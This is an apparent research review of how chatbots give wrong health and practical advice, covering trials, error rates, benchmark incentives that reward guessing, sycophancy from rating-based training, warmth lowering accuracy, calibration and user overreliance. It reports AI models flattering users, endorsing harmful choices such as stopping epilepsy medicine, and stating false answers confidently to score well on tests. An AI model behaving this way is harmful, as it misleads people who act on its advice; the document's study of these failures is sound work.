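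Users were only partly responsible for this. If a model suggests one right condition and one wrong one without making clear which fits better, the user is left with the hardest part of the task and is poorly equipped to do it. The models also made plain errors. In one conversation, a model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time and chose the right care 57 percent of the time. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could easily overestimate how safe it is.

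#### How far the result still applies

The trial ran from August to October 2024. Llama 3 and Command R+ are now old models, and OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI told Riddle that it has since dealt with some of the problems. Newer models ask more follow-up questions, which should help when people forget to mention symptoms. It is less clear that they have stopped users from drawing the wrong conclusions from the answers.

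The participants were also not ill, but were paid £2.25 each to imagine symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic and describe them less well. The trial is still a better guide to how the public fares with chatbot advice than any test of a model alone, and repeating it with current models would show how much has changed.

### The strongest evidence of benefit

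AI looks far better when researchers compare it with doctors. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment article in *Nature Medicine*, collects many of these comparisons. The table gives four of them, then two results from Microsoft's study in *Science*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes that study.

| AI system and year | Who or what the researchers tested | Measure | Doctors | AI alone |
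|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2024 | 50 doctors; six written cases based on real patients | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 92% |
| GPT-4, 2025 | 92 doctors; five written cases based on real patients | Treatment decisions | 36% | 44% |
| A Google model, 2026 | 21 doctors; actors playing patients in 100 scenarios | Appropriate plan at first visit | 72% | 95% |
| OpenAI's o1, 2026 | Doctors; 76 real emergency-room cases, in text form | Exact or near diagnosis | 55% | 67% |
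| Microsoft's MAI-DxO, 2026 | Doctors; simulations of 304 complex published cases | Correct diagnosis | 36% | 83% |
| Microsoft's MAI-DxO, 2026 | Doctors; simulations of more typical emergency cases | Correct diagnosis | 47% | 80% |

AI's advantage is large and holds across several companies' systems and several kinds of cases. GPT-4 and o1 are old models, so their scores probably understate what current models can do. But none of these results came from sick people asking an AI for help. The emergency-room cases are closest to practice because they involved real patients, and AI's advantage was smaller there than in most of the simulations.

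Microsoft's study, published on 22 October 2026, is the most impressive because MAI-DxO doesn't get all the facts at the start. It has to request information, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results arrive. The doctors could use textbooks and online references on the complex cases, and without these they scored only 22 percent. They worked alone, though, and a hospital would often send such a patient to a team of specialists. The cases came from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, so they are unusually hard for a generalist.

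MAI-DxO also differs from the chatbots people can open on their phones, because it is a program that directs a language model through the steps of a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the work, found that this direction raised the accuracy of various companies' models by 11 percentage points on average. OpenAI's o3 scored 79 percent without it, so most of the ability was already in the ordinary model. The bigger difference from everyday use is that a simulated case supplies the requested fact, while a frightened person may misunderstand the question or not know the answer.

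People who make decisions with AI advice can still do much worse than the AI alone. In the 2024 study, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent, only two points better than doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. Members of the public in the Oxford trial also gained little from a model that performed well on its own. In the 2025 study, however, doctors with GPT-4 scored 43 percent on treatment decisions, seven points better than those without it and almost level with GPT-4 alone. So people can benefit from a model's advice, at least when they have the training to judge it.

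Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. EconoTimes reports no start date. The study should show how well the system handles real patients' answers. Researchers would also have to follow the patients afterwards to find out whether they end up healthier.

For now, the argument that chatbots benefit the public depends partly on what people would otherwise use. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that the advice is much better than nothing and "better than what you would get from your second cousin". His point is reasonable for people who can't afford a doctor, but almost anyone who can open a chatbot can also open a search engine, and the Oxford control group did at least as well that way. Adam Rodman,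 a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard Medical School, recommends using chatbots to prepare for an appointment or make sense of one afterwards, but advises against using them to decide whether something is an emergency. His advice fits the evidence well, because a doctor can correct a wrong idea that a patient brings to an appointment.

### Error rates of newer models

Some widely quoted figures are for ChatGPT models that OpenAI has since retired. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, physicians reviewed advice for 37 emergency-department patients. They judged ChatGPT 3.5's advice unsafe for 41 percent of the patients and ChatGPT 4.0's unsafe for 22 percent. The figures for two purpose-built symptom checkers, Ada and WebMD, were 14 and 19 percent. The comparison is still a useful reminder that a general assistant should have to do better than specialised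 tools, as well as better than no advice.

In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 through the companies' ordinary websites (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). A third of the questions described emergencies. The questions came from public patient sites and from scenarios the team wrote, so no patient acted on the answers. A panel of clinicians had set the correct answers beforehand, and two lung specialists marked the replies without knowing which model had written them.

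| Result on the first try | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable, all 150 questions | 88% | 81% | 74% |
| Major safety error, all 150 questions | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Urgency rated too low, 50 emergencies | 8% | 16% | 22% |

ChatGPT-5.5's 8 percent is far below the 52 percent from January, but the cases and formats differed, so the gap doesn't measure progress. The newer figure is also imprecise because it comes from four errors in 50 questions, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 19 percent.

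The researchers asked every question twice, in separate conversations some days apart. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers 94 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 85 percent. The researchers didn't let the models ask for more information, which is also a weakness of the ChatGPT Health test. The figures don't cover models released since July.

The harm from an 8 percent failure rate in emergencies depends on how many people ask a chatbot for advice and what they do next. The rate would be alarming if patients relied only on the chatbot, but it would matter less if most of them went to hospital anyway.

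### From an error rate to a number of injuries

A rough calculation of how often advice leads to loss starts with OpenAI's count of 40 million people a day who ask ChatGPT about health. *Solidarity or Segregation?* (Barnhart, Comerci and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions. If the same share applies to ChatGPT and each person asks one question, about 8 million questions a day concern personal symptoms or conditions. If one in 100 of those describes an emergency, that is about 80,000 emergencies a day.

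Now suppose that ChatGPT wrongly tells 8 percent of these people that they can wait. One in ten of them stays at home because of the answer and would otherwise have gone to hospital. One in ten of those who stay at home suffers a lasting injury from the delay. The result is

40,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.08 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 64 injuries a day,

or about 23,000 a year. Changing only the error rate gives the following.

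| Emergencies wrongly told to wait | Wrong answers a day | People who stay at home because of them | Injuries a day | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 80 | 8 | about 2,900 |
| 8% | 6,400 | 640 | 64 | about 23,400 |
| 22% | 17,600 | 1,760 | 176 | about 64,200 |

Even a model that handled 99 percent of emergencies correctly would be involved in thousands of injuries a year, because so many people use it. Tragic cases can therefore keep occurring even when the error rate is very low.

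These totals are not estimates of real injuries. The error rates come from written questions about one part of the body, and the share of emergencies and both one-in-ten figures are invented. If only one symptom question in 1,000 described an emergency, every total would be a tenth as large. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite evidence that patients act on a model's medical advice regardless of its quality, which would raise the totals. The later steps in the chain have the least data. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, reviewed research on false health information from AI and found little that linked it to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm.

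The table also leaves out everyone who benefited. At an error rate of 8 percent, ChatGPT correctly tells the other 73,600 people a day to get emergency care. Most would presumably have gone anyway. But suppose 2 percent of them, or 1,472 people, would have stayed at home without the advice, and one in ten of those would have suffered a lasting injury. ChatGPT would then prevent about 147 injuries a day while causing 64. If only half a percent would have stayed at home, it would prevent about 37, and people would be worse off overall.

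In this example, ChatGPT does more good than harm only if it persuades more than about nine in every 1,000 of the people it correctly advises. A count of injuries doesn't show how many people it persuades, because someone who went to hospital in time has no reason to sue or call a reporter. The count also leaves out the cost of unnecessary appointments, which could be considerable if chatbots are as cautious with mild complaints as ChatGPT Health was in January.

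## Why models state wrong answers with confidence

Wrong answers would do less harm if chatbots sounded unsure when giving them. But chatbots often sound equally sure whether they are right or wrong, in large part because of how companies train their models and measure progress.

### Tests that reward guessing

Some errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this stage produces false statements even if all the training text is true. A model learns spelling because its patterns recur constantly, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern and may appear only once. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should give a false date for at least a fifth of birthdays. The effect of a particular herbicide on a minor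 crop like sesame is probably more like an obscure birthday than like the capital of France, which models almost never get wrong.

This explains why a model makes errors, but not why it gives wrong answers without expressing doubt. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, attribute this to the tests that companies use to compare models. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. When "I don't know" earns nothing, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that gives that answer when it is unsure, because a guess might be right.

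Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of being right about how much weedkiller to mix.

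| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(The 2025 paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. It also tested a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and gave none if they disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from its published scores.

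| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers but also lowered its accuracy by 7 points, so a company that ranked the two versions by accuracy alone would reject the safer one.

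The researchers then told the models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but still too few. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so declining every question would have scored higher. A user who explains that a mistake would have serious consequences therefore can't count on the chatbot to become careful enough.

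Nobody has trained two otherwise identical models under the two marking schemes to measure how much the tests contribute. OpenAI accepts in its plain-language summary, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, that the tests don't directly cause false answers. Companies also choose which scores to pursue. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer a third of the questions, so its maker, Anthropic, was evidently willing to accept a lower score for accuracy. The argument about the incentive is convincing, but it doesn't excuse a company that follows the incentive.

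OpenAI has moved in the same direction with some models. Its older o4-mini answered nearly every question on this test and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

### What people's ratings teach

After the first stage, companies train a model on ratings of its answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Some scores come from people, or from a second model trained to predict what people prefer.

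Suppose a rater sees two replies that give the same figure for a dose, but one adds that the figure may be wrong. A rater who can't check it may well prefer the reply that sounds sure. If raters do this often enough, training will favour a confident tone whether or not the answer is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites research by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models, which score replies during training, often gave higher scores to confident replies whether or not they were correct.

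Ratings can also teach sycophancy, because people tend to like replies that agree with them. The best-documented example is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

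According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, when 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but the company relied on the test results and released it, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up button. If people enjoy agreement, a more agreeable model will do well on both.

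OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, although its Model Spec included a rule against it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI release a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat unreliability and personality problems as reasons to hold a model back. Until then, it had used its tests for invented facts mostly to track progress, not to stop a release.

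GPT-4o remained sycophantic after OpenAI restored the previous version. Nine months later, it produced replies praising Bowen Wan's decision to come off her epilepsy medicine. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but training a model on user ratings still pushes it toward sycophancy, whichever company does it.

### Whether a warmer tone costs accuracy

Companies also train chatbots to sound warm, which can make them less accurate even when the training is meant to change only their tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style that was meant to keep the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version.

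The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four sets of questions. The average increase was 7.4 percentage points, and on medical exam questions it was 8.6. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent, so these are large changes. The increase reached 11 points when the user mentioned a false belief, such as thinking that London was the capital of France, and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. According to a summary from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the three researchers work, most models will reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm one may call coughing "an interesting response" and entertain the idea.

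Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one, so the training hadn't simply damaged them. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Something about the warm style was probably responsible.

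A user or deployer can also ask a model to be warm without retraining it. The preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that such instructions raised error rates in two models, though the increases were smaller and less consistent than those from retraining.

The experiment shows that changing a chatbot's tone can also change the accuracy of its answers. A company that adjusts a chatbot's personality therefore needs to test its accuracy again, preferably with questions from users who are upset or mistaken, since many people who ask about a frightening symptom are both. The experiment doesn't show that every friendly chatbot is inaccurate. The researchers trained for warmth alone, while a company can train for warmth and accuracy together, and all five models date from 2024.

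### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how sure a system sounds and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on 100 days, it rains on about 70 of them. Researchers test a model by asking for a percentage with each answer, grouping the answers by that percentage, and then counting how many in each group were right.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved geometry problems. The model estimated its chance of solving each problem and then tried to solve it. It solved nine of the 87 problems that counted.

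| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model solved nine open problems, which is remarkable, but its estimates implied that it would solve about 54. The estimates were still somewhat informative, since it solved problems it rated above 80 percent much more often than those it rated near 50 percent. The result exaggerates how overconfident the model is in general. It chose the problems itself and kept only those it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, which tends to select its overestimates. Predicting success on a research problem is also very different from answering a question about a rash.

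The gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller on more ordinary questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on general knowledge, logic, reading and other tasks. On average, the models were 88 percent confident and 79 percent correct. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. In one task, they guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was close. They put the chance of being within a year at 34 percent, but fewer than 10 percent of their guesses were that close.

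This pattern is unfortunate for people seeking advice, because those with an odd combination of symptoms or an unusual tax position most need a warning. Someone with a simple question could often have found the answer elsewhere.

Calibration has improved in some models. In the age-at-death task, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were on average 54 percent confident and 54 percent correct, while ordinary chat models were 67 percent confident and 53 percent correct. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower scores are better, and a model that guessed at random among four options and always claimed 25 percent confidence would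 score 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, even though it was one of the newest. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company, so a business that runs a small model to save money may be giving its customers one that is worse at assessing its own answers.

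#### Why the wording can be worse than the probabilities

In these tests the model had to state a number, but in an ordinary conversation it usually just answers, and the user doesn't see the probabilities it used to choose its words. If it gives "20 ml" a probability of 55 percent, "40 ml" 30 percent and "10 ml" 15 percent, the user may read only "Use 20 ml". The uncertainty doesn't automatically add a "probably" to the reply, because the model learns whether to hedge separately, from the kinds of reply its training rewarded.

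A model's hidden probabilities start out fairly well calibrated because the first stage of training penalizes probabilities that don't match the text. If the model were consistently too sure, becoming less sure would improve its score. This correction weakens in later training, which rewards replies that people like or that pass a test.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the change in six models whose makers have published versions from before and after the later training. They compared the probabilities the models gave to the options in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were right. The average gap rose from 4 percentage points in the early version of Qwen3 30B to 14 in the finished chatbot, and from 10 to 25 for Gemma 3 27B. Across the six models, the later training and the chat format together raised accuracy by nearly five points but widened the gap by about 16,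 so the models' probabilities became a less reliable guide to whether their answers were right.

A model's stated confidence can be inaccurate even when it is asked for a percentage. When the finished version of Llama 3.1 70B judged possible answers, its stated percentages were off by 41 points on average, while its internal probabilities were off by 11. Earlier research found that the stated percentages were more accurate for some chatbots. Most users couldn't check the internal probabilities anyway, because the companies behind the leading models often restrict access to them.

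*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points to citations, neat structure and assertive phrasing as other features of a reply that may suggest expertise. None of these depends on how probable the answer is.

### Answers that leave out the purpose

Better calibration would not prevent every harmful answer. A model could be 99 percent sure that bromide can replace chloride, and be right for some uses, but still give harmful advice because it didn't ask what the person intended to use it for, such as putting it on food.

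Kalai and colleagues exclude cases where the model misunderstands what the user meant from their 2025 analysis. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. The reply isn't false, and nobody could mark it wrong from the text alone. Their criticism of the tests still applies, because a test that accepts only right answers gives no credit for asking what the user meant. Test questions also usually include everything needed to answer them, so a model trained to do well on them gets little practice at noticing that something is missing.

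The evidence that chatbots cause harm by not asking what an answer is for comes mainly from individual cases, so it is hard to say how much harm this does compared with plain factual error. But asking often takes little time. Suppose 1,000 people ask what can replace chloride, and five of them plan to eat the substitute. Asking "What is it for?" would delay the other 995 by a few seconds and give the chatbot a chance to prevent five poisonings. Constant questions would be tiresome, and users would probably rate the chatbot badly, so the best time to ask is when the answer depends on the purpose and one plausible purpose is dangerous.

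OpenAI's newer models ask more follow-up questions, but the habit is still patchy, as the travel insurance answers in the 2026 Which? test showed.

Companies can also supply context automatically by giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations or the user's medical records. This would help when a fact such as a liver condition is missing, but it is less clear that it would help when the earlier conversations contain the user's own mistaken theory.

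### Long conversations

The conversations with Winters and Wan both became less cautious over time. A plausible explanation is that a model continues the text it is given, and after months of use that text may include hundreds of messages in which the user argues for one diagnosis and the chatbot agrees. More agreement is then the most likely continuation.

Two of the experiments described above support parts of this explanation. In the warmth study, a single sentence stating a false belief raised the error rates of the original models as well as the warm ones. Repeating the belief for weeks would probably have an effect too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when the same answer came from the user. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured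 confidence. A chatbot that has attributed someone's dizziness to a nerve disorder may therefore be more confident in that diagnosis than if the patient had suggested it. Neither experiment used long conversations, though, so applying the results to them is an inference.

Memory can carry sycophancy from one conversation to the next. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Memory can also make advice safer, such as when a chatbot remembers a user's drug allergy, so it could increase or reduce harm overall.

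Training may also miss a gradual change, because people usually rate one reply at a time. Each of Winters's replies might have looked only slightly too reassuring on its own. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that the April 2025 update gave too much weight to people's immediate reactions and too little to how their use of ChatGPT changes over months.

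After that update, OpenAI announced changes that included more hands-on testing and an optional trial period for volunteers, but no specific test of long conversations. To show that its newer models stay cautious, the company would have to test them late in a conversation as well as at the start.

A researcher could run such a test by sending one dangerous message, such as Wan's description of a blackout, to a current model in three ways: alone, after 200 messages about something unrelated, and after 200 messages in which the user argues for stopping the medicine. If the second version got a less cautious reply than the first, length itself would be part of the problem. If only the third did, the cause would be the user's theory and the chatbot's earlier agreement with it. Shortening conversations would then do little good if the chatbot's memory brought the same theory into the next one.

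## Why users do not catch the error

A confident error does no harm if the user doubts it and checks before acting. Overreliance means acting on a system's answer when it is wrong. In their review, Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as a behaviour and distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. Someone who distrusts chatbots may still follow one's advice to save time.

### Confident wording

Users often have little to go on except how sure the answer sounds. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured the effect of wording alone on groups of 45 people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, half of them in English, with only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. When the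 opening expressed strong certainty, people relied on the reply about 65 percent of the time, averaged across the four languages.

The researchers combined this figure with how often models are wrong when they sound certain:

overreliance risk = share of confident answers that are wrong × share of confident answers people rely on

GPT-4o was wrong in about 15 percent of the exam answers that it worded with strong certainty. At that rate, about 150 of every 1,000 confidently worded answers would be wrong. If people relied on 65 percent of those, they would rely on about 98 wrong answers, or about 10 percent of all the confidently worded ones.

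| Language | GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | Reliance on confident wording | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

The risk was highest in Japanese, even though GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in everyday Japanese, and the same bilingual people gave it less weight in Japanese than in English.

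The risks in the last column are rough estimates, because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. Multiplying them also assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones. Someone who could see the whole answer might recognise some errors, which would lower the risk. The risk could also be higher, because people relied even more on replies that simply stated the answer than on emphatic ones, and chatbots usually just state it.

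The models date from 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. If only 5 percent of confident answers were wrong, the risk would be about 3 percent at the same rate of reliance. But people may trust a better model more. If they relied on 90 percent of its confident answers, the risk would be 4.5 percent, which would cancel part of the improvement.

### Length and clarity

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 301 people in the United States. Each person read a model's complete replies to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities that the models had assigned to their answers internally.

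Researchers paired right answers with wrong ones and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50 percent. The models' internal probabilities favoured the right answer in 75 to 78 percent of pairs, but the figure was only 59 to 60 percent for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. Most of the useful information in the models' probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong therefore never reached the reader.

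The second experiment varied the length of the replies. The shortest gave just the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", with a median of nine words. The longest added a full explanation and had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People were more confident in the longer replies but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 percent with the longest replies and 57 percent with the shortest. Wording that expressed doubt did lower their confidence.

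The choice of questions explains some of the overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the two models that answered multiple-choice questions got only about half of them right. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot would expect better. But that doesn't explain why people had such trouble telling good answers from bad ones.

Medical answers produced a similar result. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. The researchers then showed 96 members of the public ten replies each without naming the source.

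| Reply | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| From GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| From GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

The differences between the doctors' replies and GPT-3's less accurate ones were small enough to be due to chance. Clarity might explain the result, since people found GPT-3's replies easier to understand, whether or not they were accurate. The Swiss patient also found ChatGPT clearer than his doctors. Length can't explain the result, because all three kinds of reply averaged between 40 and 47 words.

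The comparison favored GPT-3, though, because the doctors' replies were short forum messages, some with typing errors and broken sentences. Readers also could not ask what the doctors meant, as a patient in a consulting room could. The low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so not all of them were wrong. GPT-3 is now old, and current models give fewer bad answers. The study is still evidence that a bad answer can seem almost as trustworthy as a good one to a reader without medical training.

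### Warmth

People in these experiments had to judge each answer without checking it elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people could check the chatbot's answers however they liked, including with a web search or another chatbot. Each person answered six factual questions, and the chatbot answered about half of them wrongly. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited.

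Some people saw a neutral version of the chatbot's answer, while others saw the same content with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" The warm version roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer, but the researchers found no effect on whether people checked it.

The researchers emphasise the effect of warmth when the chatbot was wrong because the effect when it was right narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the two effects were almost the same size, so warmth probably made people more inclined to agree with whatever the chatbot told them. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner when asked how they had decided what to trust, and four of them said it had put them off.

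The experiments on warm models showed that training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. A company that makes its chatbot friendlier may therefore increase both the number of wrong answers and the share of them that users accept.

### A long run of good answers

The farmer in Anhui had been getting useful answers from the chatbot for more than a year when he asked it for the spraying plan. Probability theory gives a rough estimate of how much such a record is worth as evidence of reliability.

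Suppose a user starts out with no idea how reliable a chatbot is, so that every accuracy rate from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely. A run of good answers makes the high rates more plausible and the low ones less so. Averaging over all the rates, weighted by how plausible each now is, gives a formula that mathematicians call the rule of succession. If s of the first n answers were right, the chance that the next one will be right is

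(s + 1)/(n + 2).

After 50 good answers in a row, this is 51/52, or about 98 percent.

The formula works only if the next question is of the same kind as the first 50. It can fail when a chatbot handles routine questions very well but does much worse on a rare, dangerous kind.

| Kind of question | Out of 1,000 questions | Share answered correctly | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 990 | 99% | about 10 |
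| Rare and dangerous | 10 | 60% | 4 |

This chatbot is right 98.6 percent of the time overall, so the user's estimate of 98 percent is close to its average accuracy. But that estimate is far too high for the dangerous questions, which the chatbot answers correctly only 60 percent of the time. The user's record may not include any of these, since there is about a 61 percent chance (0.99^50) that none of the first 50 questions was dangerous. For a kind of question the user has never asked, n and s are both zero, and the same formula gives an estimate of one half.

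When two questions are related, a chatbot that knows about one probably knows something about the other, as with weeds in rice and weeds in sesame. But the user has to judge how closely the questions are related, and two questions about spraying look similar to someone who doesn't know that one involves a chemical that kills the crop.

In medicine, an adviser can have a good record without any skill. If 99 out of 100 headaches are harmless, a chatbot that called every headache harmless would be right 99 percent of the time but would miss every dangerous one.

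The formula also requires the user to know which earlier answers were right. If five of the 50 were slightly wrong and nobody noticed, the user would calculate 98 percent instead of the correct 46/52, or 88 percent.

### Errors that nobody points out

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much it matters whether people find out about earlier errors. In their first three experiments, 671 students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Most then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer in some groups and always for the wrong one in others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

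Some students learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did. The table gives the share who switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Student's view before the fifth conversation | Correct answers revealed | Switched, after four right answers from the assistant | Switched, after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
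| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

When students never learned the correct answers, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The difference in the last row could be chance. Feedback helped a lot, but 61 percent of the unsure students still switched after learning that the assistant had been wrong every time. Students in that group rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at an average of only 2.5 out of 7.

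The conversations also made people more confident but not more accurate. Among the unsure students who received feedback, average confidence in their answer to the last question rose from 21 to 76 percent, while the share who were right went from 51 to 47 percent.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers had instructed the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false statements, whereas a chatbot that gives wrong advice by mistake usually has no such instructions. The students also had nothing to lose by being wrong. The assistant's arguments mattered too, because in the third experiment a bare statement of the answer persuaded 17 percent of students and a conversation persuaded 42 percent.

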